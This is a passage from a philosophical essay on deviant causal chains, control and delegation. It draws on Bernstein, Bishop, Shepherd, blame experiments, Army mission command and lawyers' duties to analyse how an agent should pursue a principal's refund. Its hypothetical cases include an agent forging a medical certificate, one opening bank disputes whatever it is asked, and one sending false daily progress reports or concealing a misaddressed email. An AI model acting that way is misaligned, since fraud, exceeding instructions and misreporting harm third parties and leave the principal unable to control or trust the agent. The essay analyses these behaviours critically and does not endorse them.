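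Bernstein, in *Moral Luck and Deviant Causation*, considers how such differences affect moral responsibility. In one of her cases, a woman shoots at a man, and the bullet ricochets off a rock and kills him. Bernstein thinks the woman is still responsible for the death, because the process is not so different from the intended one. In another, an assassin misses, and the noise startles a sleeping cassowary, a large flightless bird, which mauls the victim to death. The usual intuition is that the assassin is not responsible for the death, though he is still responsible for trying to kill.

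Bernstein finds this puzzling because bad luck does not usually excuse people. If two equally drunk drivers set off for home and one kills a pedestrian, that driver is responsible for a death, even though the only difference between them is luck. Yet luck in the causal process seems to reduce the assassin's responsibility. She considers several explanations of the contrast and doubts that any works, partly because she sees no principled way to say how strange a process must be before it reduces responsibility.

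Bernstein's work on the law includes a case meant to show how hard it would be to measure such differences. Maya plans to poison Tegan at 10 p.m., as storm clouds roll in, for dramatic effect. She is late mixing the poison, arrives at 10:45 and instead pushes Tegan off a balcony under a clear sky. Bernstein asks exactly how far this diverges from the plan, and thinks the answer is mostly a matter of intuition.

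But we don't need a measurement to decide whether Maya killed Tegan intentionally. By the time she pushed, Maya had a new plan, and the push went just as she expected. Mele and Moser's comparison uses the evidence a person has when they act, so the abandoned plan to use poison doesn't count against the killing being intentional.

A large departure from an earlier plan can therefore be harmless, even though a small physical difference was serious in Ann's case. It may be better to ask whether the actor's reasons for expecting success also explain the success than to ask how closely events resembled the plan. Ann expected Harry to get a blue slip because she kept blue slips in her left pocket, but that is not why he got one. The footballer expected to score because he had kicked the ball hard and on target, and he did score for that reason, despite the goalkeeper's touch.

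By this test, the bullet that ricochets off the rock kills by luck, assuming it would otherwise have missed. The woman may still be responsible for the death, as Bernstein holds, because she tried to kill a man with a bullet and her bullet killed him.

Courts face a related problem in negligence cases, where the defendant planned no harm and courts compare what happened with what the defendant could have foreseen. Bernstein describes two cases that were decided differently. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a railway engine was travelling far above the speed limit. To avoid hitting Bunting's train, the operator reversed the throttle, shut off the engine and jumped. The trains still collided, and although the crash did not immediately hurt Bunting, it restarted the engine, which then struck and injured him. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled in his favour, despite the improbable route to his injury.

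In *Mauney v. Gulf Refining Co.*, a company negligently started a fire, and a woman who ran a bakery across the street picked up her child and fled. She tripped over a chair in the bakery and had a miscarriage. The Supreme Court of Mississippi ruled for the company, reasoning that the company could not have been expected to foresee a chair that she had not seen at her feet.

### Experiments on blame and intentionality

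In 2003, the psychologists Pizarro, Uhlmann and Bloom published four experiments on how ordinary people judge causal deviance. Alicke and Rose explain in *Culpable Control and Causal Deviance* that Pizarro and his colleagues adapted their cases from Chisholm's and used the term for an intended outcome that comes about in an unanticipated way. In the experiments, people gave less blame, and less praise, when intention, cause and outcome were all present but not connected in the usual way.

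This suggests that other people share the philosophers' intuitions about deviant chains. But people also consider what the actor was trying to do. *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance* (Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney, 2015) examined cases such as a gunman whose hand slips, but whose bullet ricochets off a rock into his target. People judged immoral actions of this kind more intentional than morally neutral ones.

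Alicke and Rose explain such findings with the culpable control model. On this model, people who disapprove of someone want to blame them, and they interpret ambiguous evidence about causes and intentions in ways that justify the blame. The model predicts that disapproval will have little effect when the evidence is clear.

One of the experiments they review tested this. Participants read about a man called Turnbull who comes home, finds a stranger on the stairs and shoots him. In some versions the stranger was a dangerous ex-convict who had broken in, and in others he was a doctor who had come to feed the cat. People blamed Turnbull more for shooting the doctor, even when an autopsy showed that a brain tumour would have killed the victim within weeks. But when the autopsy showed that an aneurysm had struck at almost the same moment as the bullet, the victim's character no longer affected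 how much they blamed Turnbull.

*Causal deviance and the ascription of intent and blame* (Rogers, Alicke and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments on how undergraduates judge intent. In one, 234 participants read about Melissa, who has never fired a gun. Furious with her husband, she shoots at him from a car without taking aim, and the bullet hits him in the heart. Some participants read that Melissa had been abusing her husband, and others that he had been abusing her.

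The shot was equally wild in both versions. Participants rated the killing from 0 (completely accidental) to 10 (completely intentional), and the average was 7.7 when Melissa was the abuser and 6.3 when she was the victim. Their average blame ratings for her were 9.0 in the first version and 6.9 in the second. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they thought she had wanted to kill him.

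In a smaller experiment, 93 participants read a story in which a woman fires at a window to scare off an intruder. The bullet ricochets off a beam and narrowly misses her neighbour, who had walked in through an open door. Participants rated her intent to injure him higher when the story described her as quarrelsome and disliked than when it described him that way (averages of 4.7 and 3.2 on an 11-point scale).

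The remaining experiment, with 299 participants, bears most directly on plans. A hijacker points a gun at Robert, a pilot, and orders him to fly to Cuba, which he does. Participants rated how far they agreed that he flew there intentionally, from 0 to 10, and how much he was to blame:

| What participants read about Robert | Intentional | To blame |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| He was secretly delighted, because his mistress lived in Cuba | 5.3 | 3.7 |
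| He had been planning to divert the flight to Cuba anyway | 6.7 | 5.9 |

In the last version, the flight matched Robert's plan, but he also had a reason to comply because there was a gun to his head. Participants seem to have treated the match as evidence that he acted intentionally, even though his plan may have had little to do with what happened. This is a reason to be careful with tests that only compare a plan with an outcome.

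Rogers and colleagues argue that people blamed the disliked characters first and adjusted their judgments of intent to fit. Their statistical analysis is consistent with that order but cannot establish it, because they measured blame and intent together after each story. None of the three experiments compared a strange route with a normal one, so they do not measure how much a departure from the plan lowers blame.

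In *Luck and Intentional Action*, Quillien offers an explanation that starts with causation rather than blame. On this account, people consider an action intentional if they see a strong causal link between the person's desire for the outcome and the outcome. When the outcome is left to chance, they see the desire as a weak cause and so judge the action less intentional. The gunman's desire would presumably count as a weak cause of a death that depended on a herd of pigs.

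Most of these studies concern harm, whereas a principal with a refund is judging a success. Kupfer et al. (2026) report in *Mental states* that blame falls sharply when people see a harmful outcome as uncontrollable, but that praise does not fall in the same way for helpful outcomes they see as uncontrollable. This is in some tension with the reduced praise that Pizarro, Uhlmann and Bloom found, although an outcome can follow an unplanned route without being wholly uncontrollable. If Kupfer et al. are right, a principal who is pleased to have the money may be too quick to praise an agent that was merely lucky.

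### The principal's plan and the agent's

These tests all assume that the person who plans is also the one who acts. In delegation, the principal and the agent each have a plan, and the agent can follow its own exactly while departing from the principal's. If the principal planned to get a refund by email but the agent planned to get it through a bank dispute, and did, Shaffer, Searle, and Mele and Moser could all agree that the agent obtained the refund intentionally.

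One advantage of the plan standard, which holds the agent to the principal's plan, is predictability. A principal who knows the route can arrange other matters around it. They can assure a friend who works at the venue that nobody will make a fuss, and they know what to expect when the manager replies. They can also check progress by asking whether the email has gone out. An agent that improvises may get the money sooner, but the principal can't rely on knowing what it will do.

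A stronger argument is that the principal may have reasons that the agent cannot see. The manager may be hard of hearing and hate the phone, or the principal may want a written record in case the matter goes to court. The principal who hopes to book the hall again in the spring might have suggested an email because it is a mild way to ask. An agent that keeps to the plan respects these reasons without having to know them, while substituting its own route risks going against a reason it didn't guess.

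This argument is strongest when the principal has specified a means. Often the agent has only an instruction and must infer the plan behind it. Bernstein similarly argues that in criminal law, a test that closely compared events with a defendant's plan would need direct access to the defendant's intentions, which courts can only infer from what the defendant said and did. The agent can ask its principal, but this takes some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

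The plan standard works poorly when the plan is blank, outdated or blocked. A principal who has thought only about getting the money back gives the agent no route to follow. A plan may also be sensible when the principal makes it but useless by the time the agent carries it out. Suppose the principal plans on Monday to email the venue for a refund, and on Tuesday the venue announces that it will consider only requests made through its website. In Shepherd's terms, emailing is no longer a good plan because it no longer reliably leads to a refund, but the agent may be the only one who knows this.

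A plan is blocked when the agent cannot carry it out at all, as when the venue's mailbox is full. An agent that holds strictly to the plan standard can then only stop and report the problem. That is sensible if the principal can reply in time, but if the venue's refund deadline is that evening, waiting could cost the principal 2,000 dollars.

Keil's distinction between adapting to an incident and being rescued by luck helps here, although it needs some adjustment for two people. When an agent finds the mailbox full and phones instead, it changes its own plan but not that of the principal, who still thinks an email is on its way. From the principal's side, the phone call fits Keil's description of a deviant chain, in which the desired result "does materialize, but not in the way planned or foreseen."

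But Keil refuses to count such results as intentional because they match the plan by pure chance. He says that someone who succeeds like that is merely "nature's handyman." A refund by phone doesn't happen by chance, because the agent noticed the obstacle and dealt with it, and it would probably deal with the next one too. If the principal's worry is whether the agent will succeed again, an agent that adapts is therefore less worrying than one that succeeds by luck. The principal might still object to how the agent adapts, since forging a certificate after a refusal is also an adaptation.

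A defender of the plan standard could say that the principal's plan already covers adaptations, because the plan was simply to have the agent deal with it. Some principals do have plans like that. But all five routes to the refund fit that description, so a standard that uses it gives the agent no guidance about which to take. The plan needs more content than that, and the verdicts then depend on how much. The table compares the five routes with a plan to email the venue and with a looser plan to ask the venue by any medium:

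| Route | Did the agent's own plan work as expected? | Plan to email the venue | Plan to ask the venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Yes | Fits | Fits |
| Phone call | Yes | Departs | Fits |
| Bank dispute | Yes | Departs | Departs |
| Forged certificate | Yes | Fits, with an addition | Fits, with an addition |
| Misaddressed email | No | Fits, by luck | Fits, by luck |

If email was part of the plan, the standard rules out the phone call, though hardly any principal would mind it. The looser plan allows the call but still rules out the bank dispute. That will please a principal who wants the hall in the spring, but annoy one whose letters the venue has ignored for a month.

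The forged certificate is the hardest case for the plan standard. The agent emailed the venue and asked for the money, as planned, and only added an attachment. A rule against doing anything the plan doesn't contain would exclude the forgery, but it would also exclude looking up the booking number and writing a subject line, which the principal didn't plan for either. Keil's point that events are always more detailed than plans applies to the agent's work too, since nobody can carry out a plan without adding to it. Explaining why a booking number is a harmless addition and a forged certificate is not requires considering the principal's other interests and what the agent owes the venue, as well as the plan.

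The misaddressed email, by contrast, fits the principal's plan better than the phone call does, and one can see the fault only by comparing what happened with the agent's own evidence, as Mele and Moser do with Ann. Their forecaster would know which address the agent had typed but would not share the agent's false belief that it was the venue's usual address, so would have no reason to predict a refund. If the agent reports that it emailed the venue and the venue paid, the principal will not know that anything went wrong.

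## Control over the result: Bishop's sensitivity condition and the second agent

Davidson pointed out that any plan, however detailed, can be fulfilled in unwanted ways. In an example from Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Ian means to shoot Jen through the forehead, and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero takes control of it halfway and guides it there. Di Nucci thinks Ian did not kill Jen, because he did not control the shot. Lack of control would also explain the standard cases, since the climber does not control his hands when they loosen, and nobody controls the frightened pigs.

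This suggests asking whether the intention controlled the result, regardless of the plan. But "control" could mean that the result would have been different had the actor intended something else, or that the actor would have succeeded in most similar situations. The two usually go together, but when only one holds, a principal may care about one and not the other.

### Bishop's conditions

The philosopher John Bishop developed the first idea in *Natural Agency* (1989), a defence of the causal theory of action. His definition covers basic actions, which people perform without doing something else first, such as raising an arm. Aguilar, in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, quotes it in full. Someone performs a basic action intentionally if and only if:

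1. They have a basic intention to do it.
2. Having that intention causes them to behave in the way the action requires.
3. The causal mechanism that leads from the intention to the behaviour satisfies the sensitivity condition.
4. If the mechanism involves feedback, the feedback returns to that person's own central mental processes, if it returns to anyone's.

Shepherd quotes Bishop's explanation that behaviour is sensitive to an intention if, over a sufficiently wide range of differences, the behaviour would have differed correspondingly had the content of the intention been different. For example, someone who raises an arm to shoulder height would have raised it higher, or raised the other arm, if they had intended to.

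The climber fails this condition. Suppose he had intended to let go with only his left hand, or to lower the other man by a metre first. Either intention could have unnerved him just as badly, and both hands would have loosened in the same way. His grip loosened because he had a terrible thought, but how it loosened did not depend on the thought's exact content.

Bishop's definition covers only bodily movement, but the same question applies to later events in the causal chain. If the gunman had meant to shoot someone else nearby and had missed just as badly, the pigs would probably have trampled the same victim.

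One worry is that the sensitivity condition demands too much precision. Shepherd discusses an example that Erasmus Mayr takes from Scott Sehon, in which a baseball pitcher tries to move his arm at 70 miles per hour and succeeds. He might have moved it at 70 even if he had tried for 69 or 71, yet he surely moved his arm intentionally. The example is a problem for Mayr's target, Christopher Peacocke's stricter version of the condition, which requires a one-to-one correspondence between intention and behaviour. Bishop requires only that behaviour be sensitive to a sufficiently wide range of differences in intention, and the pitcher presumably could have moved his arm at 40 miles per hour if he had intended to.

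Mayr's other example is harder. One man can wiggle his ears, but in only one way, never faster or slower. Another man can't wiggle his ears, but once, by a fluke, his intention to wiggle them makes them wiggle. Both men's ears would have stayed still without the intention, but a slightly different intention would not have produced a slightly different wiggle in either case. Sensitivity therefore doesn't distinguish the skill from the fluke. Shepherd replies that we have to look at more occasions, because only the first man could do it again.

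Agents sometimes have tools that resemble those ears. If a venue's website offers a single button marked "request refund," a change of intention can make little difference.

### When the chain runs through another person

Philosophers have also tested the sensitivity condition on causal chains that include another person's intentional action, which seem closer to delegation. Peacocke offered the best-known case in 1979. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from the patient's brain, then decides to stimulate the patient's nerves to produce exactly the intended movement. The movement is highly sensitive to the patient's intention, because the neurophysiologist would have produced a different movement if the patient had intended one. But most philosophers who discuss the case deny that the patient acted.

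In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) quotes Bishop's diagnosis that it is "wholly up to the neurophysiologist" how the patient's body moves. Bishop thinks this holds even if the neurophysiologist adopts a general policy of matching the patient's intentions.

Bishop compares this with a case in which an assistant holds together the wires that connect some of a patient's nerves. The patient intends to raise an arm, the signal passes through the wires, and the arm goes up. This chain also depends on another person's intentional action, holding the wires. Yet the patient seems to have raised the arm intentionally, with the assistant only doing what a nerve would do.

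Peacocke's own solution was to require that the chain from intention to movement not run through another person's intentions. Aguilar objects that this is arbitrary. Causal theorists normally trace causes through wires, nerves and other people's actions, so they need to explain why another person's intention should break the chain. The rule also gives the wrong result in the assistant's case.

Bishop distinguished the two cases by who receives the feedback. Most actions take time, and people adjust them by monitoring how their body is moving. When the assistant holds the wires, information about the arm's position still reaches the patient, who can correct the movement. In Peacocke's case, it goes to the neurophysiologist, who makes the corrections. The last of Bishop's four conditions, which he presented as the "Final Breakthrough" in the search for a complete definition, therefore excludes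 the neurophysiologist's involvement but allows the assistant's.

Aguilar replies that if the neurophysiologist can carry signals from the patient's brain to the patient's arm, he can also carry feedback from the arm to the brain. The feedback would then reach both the neurophysiologist and the patient, so where it goes could no longer explain why the patient isn't acting. Bishop can hardly deny that another person can relay signals, since the assistant relays them. The objection seems right, because receiving feedback about movements that someone else is choosing doesn't give the patient any more control over them.

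Aguilar also imagines a patient who tries to guide a limb using visual feedback from mirrors and fake images, and happens to succeed. The feedback reaches the right mind but is not about the limb. (In a 1963 experiment by T. I. Nielsen, people watched another person's hand move exactly as their own did and strongly believed it was theirs.) Bishop could require the feedback to originate in the movement, but Aguilar notes that Bishop would then have to say what counts as getting information in the right way, which raises problems of deviance again.

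Buckareff gives more importance to whose goals the second person serves. He discusses a case by the philosopher Derk Pereboom, in which neuroscientists press a button to make a man called Plum reason more selfishly, so that he decides to commit a murder. Buckareff argues that Plum does not really make that decision, because the neuroscientists are steering the process towards an outcome they want. If they had instead pledged always to help Plum achieve his own goals, they would be like a reliable brain implant and would share responsibility with him for what he decided.

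Buckareff does not think it is enough for the two sets of goals to match. In another of his examples, Maria intends to donate to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist who wants her to give to any famine charity intervenes to make sure that she does. Maria's donation goes where she wanted, but the neuroscientist was not working for her. The intervener could also be a device. If it carried out Maria's intentions only when they suited its designer, it would serve the designer's goals.

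This is a natural way to separate helpers from manipulators, though it is in some tension with Bishop's remark about the neurophysiologist. If a policy of matching someone's intentions does not restore their control, it isn't obvious why a pledge to serve their goals should, unless the pledge is harder to abandon.

### Why delegation is different

A principal doesn't need to settle this dispute, because ordinary dealings between people have a different structure, as Aguilar points out in a footnote. They begin with one person's basic action and end with another's, whereas the chain in the neurophysiologist's case is supposed to end in the patient's own basic action, produced with somebody else's help. For example, a principal types a request for a refund, and the agent reads it and makes a phone call. The call is the agent's action, and nobody needs to show that it was also the principal's.

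Delegation is therefore not defective just because the decision was up to the agent. Bishop complained that a second person like the neurophysiologist leaves the patient with "at best, only indirect control" over their own body. But a principal only ever has indirect control over what an agent does, and that is usually what they wanted when they handed over the task.

Two of Bishop's requirements are still useful when a second agent acts for the principal. The result should vary with what the principal wants, and the principal should receive reports of what is happening.

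Aguilar's mirrors suggest adding to the second requirement that the reports should depend on what actually happened. An agent that reports "Contacted the venue, awaiting reply" every morning, whether or not it has contacted anyone, gives feedback of a sort. The principal might even get the refund while relying on these reports, but would be guided by the equivalent of fake images.

A principal's control also depends on when the agent reports. Di Nucci draws on Harry Frankfurt's idea of guidance, which Frankfurt illustrated in 1978 with a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the controls, but the car is still under his guidance because he is prepared to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. In the same way, a principal who reads "I'll email the manager this afternoon" and does nothing is still guiding the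 task. A principal who first hears about the email on Friday, after the money has arrived, has had no chance to intervene.

### Changing the instruction

One could test how sensitive an agent is by giving it the original refund request and nine variations, then counting how often the result matches what was asked. The variations might ask for only 1,500 of the 2,000 dollars, for a credit towards a spring booking, for half the money to go to a sister who paid half the deposit, or for the agent to drop the matter.

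Suppose one agent produces the corresponding result in nine cases out of ten. Another opens a bank dispute for the full 2,000 dollars whatever the request says, so its result corresponds only in the one case where the principal wants exactly that. The two agents look equally good on the original request, but the second agent's behaviour merely coincides with what the principal wanted, like that of the neuroscientist who wanted a famine charity to get some money. Bishop gives no figure for a sufficiently wide range, but he would presumably accept nine in ten and reject one in ten.

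Sensitivity doesn't rule out every kind of luck, however. The agent that emailed the wrong address happened to reach the venue's owner. If the principal had asked for 1,500 dollars, the email would have asked for that amount and the owner would have paid it. If the principal had wanted a credit, the owner would have arranged one. The misaddressed email could also score nine out of ten, because the agent was lucky in whose mailbox it reached, and changing the instruction doesn't change that.

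### Changing the circumstances

Shepherd instead assesses control by keeping the intention fixed and varying the circumstances. In one example, a bad baseball player called Frankie shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run, exactly as he intended. If Frankie had the same intention but the speed and height of the ball or the tiredness of his muscles were slightly different, he would hardly ever hit another home run.

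Control on this account is a success rate over a well-chosen set of circumstances, so how much control a person has depends on what counts as success. If Bill throws a dart in 100 such circumstances and hits the bullseye in 11, his degree of control over hitting it is 0.11. If the dart lands within five inches of the bullseye in 82, his degree of control over getting that close is 0.82.

Shepherd uses this definition of control to say when a plan leads to behaviour in a non-deviant way. First, the behaviour must fit the plan to a degree within the actor's normal range across similar circumstances. Second, the behaviour must come about by causal pathways that lead to that degree of fit often enough when the actor takes them. Third, the plan must be among the causes. Defining control by rates of success also gives Shepherd an answer to Keil's objection that a causal theory of action cannot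 rely on the idea of control.

The requirement about pathways is important for judging a single success. Suppose that in 100 similar cases where an agent writes to the correct address, the venue pays in 92. In 100 cases where it writes to a wrong address, the message reaches someone willing and able to pay in only 3. If the agent gets one address in ten wrong, its overall success rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.92 + 0.1 \times 0.03 = 0.831$$

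or about 83 percent. That is a respectable record, and someone who looked only at the total might conclude that any refund this agent obtained was under its control. But a refund that came through a wrong address came by a pathway that works 3 percent of the time.

On Shepherd's account, a low success rate doesn't always make a success deviant. He considers an actor whose planned behaviour works in only 4 percent of cases. If the successes and failures come by different pathways, he would separate them, but if they come by the same one, he counts them all as non-deviant and says that succeeding involved some luck. An agent asking for a refund from a venue known for refusing them might be in this position. It does everything properly, usually gets nothing, and is lucky when the venue pays, but the payment still comes about in an ordinary way.

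Much depends on which circumstances count as similar. Shepherd's example is Tormund, who is both anxious and well rested. His success looks like a fluke compared with other occasions when he was anxious, but normal compared with those when he was rested. Shepherd proposes starting from the actual situation and including every relevant factor, so Tormund's anxiety and rest both count.

The difficulty with the misaddressed email remains. If the owner's possession of that mailbox is a fixed part of the situation, writing to it works nearly every time. Shepherd accepts a similar verdict about an angel balanced so precariously on a pin that any movement will carry out its intention to fall. He says that whatever the angel does, its fall is non-deviantly caused, because success is easy in that situation. One could say the same of an agent whose wrong address leads to the right person.

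A principal who is deciding whether to give the agent another task, however, should include the ownership of the mailbox among the things that vary. The 3 percent figure is therefore right for deciding whether to trust the agent's address book, though perhaps not for describing what happened on that one occasion.

Shepherd also disagrees with Bishop about an actor who can carry out one plan in many circumstances but not any slight variation of it. Under Bishop's definition, this actor lacks control. Shepherd thinks the actor can exercise control over that plan and only shouldn't change it. The agent that always opens a bank dispute may be like this. If its disputes succeed in 90 cases out of 100, a principal who wants a dispute can rely on it, but one who might want something else cannot.

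### Dice and free throws

Reliability may also be too weak a notion of control. Mele and Moser include reliable control among their four conditions for intentional action. They describe Mike, who will win 20 dollars if he throws anything except two sixes with a pair of fair dice. His chance of winning is 35/36, or about 97 percent, and he throws a seven. Mele and Moser say that he did not intentionally avoid throwing two sixes, because he had no control over which sides landed face up.

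Shepherd disagrees, though he admits that his answer is unintuitive. He compares Mike with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92 percent of his free throws. Nash sometimes misses because he failed to concentrate, but sometimes he misses despite doing everything he can. Shepherd thinks we can't ask Nash to be more reliable than that, and Mike is even more reliable.

Some philosophers have answered that control requires the ability to improve one's chances. Shepherd thinks Joshua Gert has refuted this, since a person can intentionally kill someone with a device that has a fixed 92 percent chance of working.

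Sensitivity better explains why Mike seems different from Nash. If Mike had wanted two sixes, he would have thrown the dice in much the same way and would almost certainly have failed, whereas Nash could miss on purpose whenever he liked. So Nash's results depend on what he is trying to do in a way that Mike's do not, even though Mike gets what he wants more often.

Ordinary judgments seem to reflect both reliability and sensitivity. Quillien reviews experiments by Ericson and colleagues in which characters want a pink gumball from a machine that dispenses gumballs at random. People judged that a character got a pink gumball more intentionally when the odds were better, although no skill was involved. They also judged it more intentional when she could have used a second machine that held mostly grey gumballs, although the odds of getting pink from the chosen machine were the same. Quillien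 attributes the second result to what the character would have done if she had wanted grey. With two machines, she would have used the other one, but with only one, she would have pulled the same handle and probably got pink anyway.

The answer can also depend on which alternative intention we consider. Quillien discusses a case in which Joan pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Box eight, which contains poison, opens and Bill dies, as Joan wanted. People tend to say that she intentionally killed Bill but deny that she intentionally opened box eight, although each had a one-in-ten chance and neither could happen without the other. Quillien points out that Joan would not have pulled the lever if she had not wanted Bill dead, but would still have pulled it if she had wanted to open box three.

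Moral disapproval may also affect such judgments. *The Butler Problem Revisited* discusses a man called Brown, who is as likely to succeed in shooting Smith as he is to roll a six. People are tempted to call only the shooting intentional, and the philosopher E. J. Lowe is among those who attribute this to morality. Judgments about killings are therefore a doubtful guide to how much control someone needs over a refund to bring it about intentionally.

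Whether reliability is enough for a principal depends on how settled their wishes are. If a venue's software refunds 97 percent of cancelled bookings when it receives any message from the customer, whatever the message says, then an agent that writes to the venue is in Mike's position. A principal who wants the money back has no complaint and can expect the same result next time, but one who changes their mind and asks for a credit will find that the agent never controlled what the venue did.

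### Controlled but unwanted

The table gives both measures for four ways of getting the deposit back. The figures are invented for illustration, and those in the last column are based on the assumption that who owns a mistyped address varies.

| Route | Result corresponds to changed instruction (out of 10) | Original request succeeds in similar circumstances (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the correct address | 9 | 92 |
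| Email to a wrong address | 9 | 3 |
| Bank dispute, whatever the request | 1 | 90 |
| Email with a forged medical certificate | 9 | 95 |

Together, the two measures count against the wrong address and the agent that always opens a dispute. But the forged certificate does at least as well as the honest email on both measures. If the principal had asked for 1,500 dollars, the agent would have sent the certificate with a request for 1,500. And since venues tend to make exceptions for illness, forgery might well succeed more often than a plain request.

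Better feedback wouldn't change this result. The agent could report truthfully that it had forged a certificate and that the venue had paid. If it announced the forgery in advance, the principal could forbid it, but they would object because of what they think of forgery, not because they lacked control over the refund.

The test gives the right verdict if the route counts as part of the result. If the principal wants a refund without fraud, a fraudulent refund does not vary with what the principal wants. But this adds the principal's wishes about means to the test, and someone then has to find out what those wishes are. Changing the instruction won't always reveal them. The forger might have left out the certificate if the principal had written "and don't lie to them." It would then be sensitive to every word of its instructions and still forge a certificate whenever they didn't mention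 lying.

Control over a result rules out reaching it by luck, but not by means the principal doesn't want. Control can even make those means worse. A principal who learns that an agent's honest emails work 92 times in 100 has a reason to give it more tasks, but learning that its forgeries work 95 times in 100 would be a reason to take away its access to their email.

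## How far people who delegate are indifferent to means

The forged certificate does as well as an honest email on every measure of control, so an agent can't rule out the forgery without knowing something about what its principal will accept. If principals cared only about results, as people who delegate sometimes claim, the agent could take whichever route was most likely to work. Several institutions have rules about who chooses the means when one person acts for another, and these rules are some evidence of what principals usually leave open. Experiments and usage records provide newer evidence of what people do when they hand tasks to AI systems.

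### Paying for a result

US tax law separates control over results from control over means. Under the general rule in the IRS guidance page *Independent contractor defined*, a worker is an independent contractor if the payer has the right to control only the result of the work, and not what the worker will do or how. If the payer also has the right to control those details, the worker is an employee. Doctors, vets, accountants and auctioneers who offer their services to the public are generally contractors, though their status depends on the facts of each case.

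Many people therefore pay for results without acquiring any right to direct the method. But the rule concerns who has the right to control the method, not how much they care about it. The IRS adds that a worker with freedom of action is still an employee if the employer has the legal right to control the details, and an employer may hold that right for years without caring enough to use it. Conversely, someone who takes a dog to an independent vet has no right to direct the operation, but would be horrified to learn that the vet had skipped the anaesthetic. People give up control over means for many reasons, including not knowing enough to use it, and the tax classification doesn't depend on the reason.

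### Orders that leave the method open

Army commanders have the authority to dictate methods, but US doctrine encourages them not to. The U.S. Army's manual on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), quotes General George Patton's advice, "Never tell people how to do things." It calls this approach mission command, in which commanders issue "mission orders" that emphasise "the results to be attained, not how they are to achieve them."

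Commanders have practical reasons to leave the means to their subordinates, since no plan can cover every possibility in war and the subordinate on the spot often understands the situation better. In Sicily in July 1943, for example, winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups of them attacked whatever German or Italian forces were nearby, cut communications and set up roadblocks. Much of this departed from the plan but served its purpose, which was to protect the troops about to land by sea.

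Commanders who use mission command can still object to many of the methods their subordinates might choose. Subordinates may use their initiative only within the limits of the "commander's intent," a short statement of the operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. They should keep to the plan until it no longer suits the situation, and before departing from it they must consider whether doing so would disrupt the coordination of the whole operation. Their decisions should also be ethical. How much a commander leaves open varies with the task. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise coordination, while the plan for fighting on the ground afterwards can be less detailed. Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so they must answer for the methods their subordinates choose.

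The Army's model of a good order is a letter that Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and do all the damage he could to the enemy's war resources, and left him "free to execute it in your own way." But in the next sentence, Grant asked Sherman to submit his plan of operation as early as he could.

Grant needed to see the plan because he was directing several armies at once, so he was not indifferent to Sherman's methods. Sherman evidently understood this, since he promised in his reply to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant may have cared about Sherman's method only because it could affect other results he wanted. But that still gave him a reason to reject some routes, and a subordinate who considered only the assigned task would miss it. The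 principal who hopes to book the hall again in the spring is in much the same position as Grant.

A manual is limited evidence of how commanders behave. While the Army was preparing this one, General Townsend, who headed its training and doctrine command, said that some soldiers saw "a significant difference between what Mission Command should be versus what actually happens." According to the U.S. Army, senior leaders thought that mandatory training had taken opportunities to lead away from junior leaders. If so, the Army was leaving less to junior leaders' judgment in practice than its doctrine recommended.

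### Lawyers and their clients

Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2(a), a lawyer must abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the representation and must consult the client about the means of pursuing them (*Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2021). The duty to consult would be pointless if clients had no views about means.

The association's comments on the rule, reprinted in the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.2. Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority*, specify what those views tend to concern. Clients normally defer to their lawyers on technical, legal and tactical matters, but lawyers usually defer to their clients on expense and on concern for third persons who might be harmed. Expense and harm to others are both features of the means, so the comments describe people who care about some features of a route and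 are indifferent to others.

The refund routes fit this division fairly well. Whether to phone or write is a tactical matter. A bank dispute takes money from the venue against its will, so a lawyer following the usual practice would leave that decision to the client. Neither of them can choose to use the forged certificate, because the rule forbids a lawyer to assist in fraud, whatever the client wants.

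Client and lawyer can also change which decisions each of them makes. A client may authorise a specific action in advance, and the lawyer may rely on that authorisation unless circumstances change materially or the client revokes it. They may also agree to exclude particular means that the client thinks too costly or the lawyer finds repugnant or imprudent.

States word the rule differently. In the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation*, the lawyer consults the client about the means that the lawyer "shall choose to pursue," which seems to give the lawyer the last word. The American Bar Association's comments leave disagreements about means unresolved, but note that the lawyer may withdraw and the client may dismiss the lawyer. New Hampshire removed the model rule's list of decisions that belong to the client, such as whether to settle a case or to testify, because lawyers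 might wrongly take the list to be complete. The drafters presumably worried that a client would care about a decision nobody had thought to list.

### When the means is part of the end

A lawyer and client may disagree about whether something is a means at all, as they did in *McCoy v. Louisiana*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2018. Prosecutors charged Robert McCoy with murdering his estranged wife's mother, stepfather and son, and sought the death penalty. McCoy insisted that he had been out of the state and that corrupt police had killed them. His lawyer, Larry English, considered the evidence overwhelming and thought the best hope of saving McCoy's life was to admit the killings and argue that McCoy had lacked the specific intent required for first-degree murder. McCoy was furious and objected repeatedly, but English told the jury that his client had committed three murders.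 The jury found McCoy guilty and returned three death verdicts.

The Supreme Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three. English had treated the admission as a means of avoiding execution, but Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that such decisions are "choices about what the client's objectives in fact are." A client might want above all to avoid the disgrace of admitting that he killed members of his family. Or he might think life in prison not worth living and prefer to risk death for even a small chance of acquittal.

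These two clients would have different complaints about English. The client who dreads disgrace wants the denial for its own sake, just as a principal might want to send the venue a written apology whether or not it produces a refund. The client who would rather die than spend his life in prison may not mind the admission in itself, but he would object that it gives up the outcome he wants most for one he doesn't value.

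Defendants who complain about a lawyer's error ordinarily must show that it harmed their case. The Court did not require this of McCoy, because the issue was his autonomy, not his lawyer's competence. The violation was complete once the trial judge let English take over a decision that belonged to McCoy. An agent can therefore wrong its principal by its choice of route even if no other route would have led to a better result.

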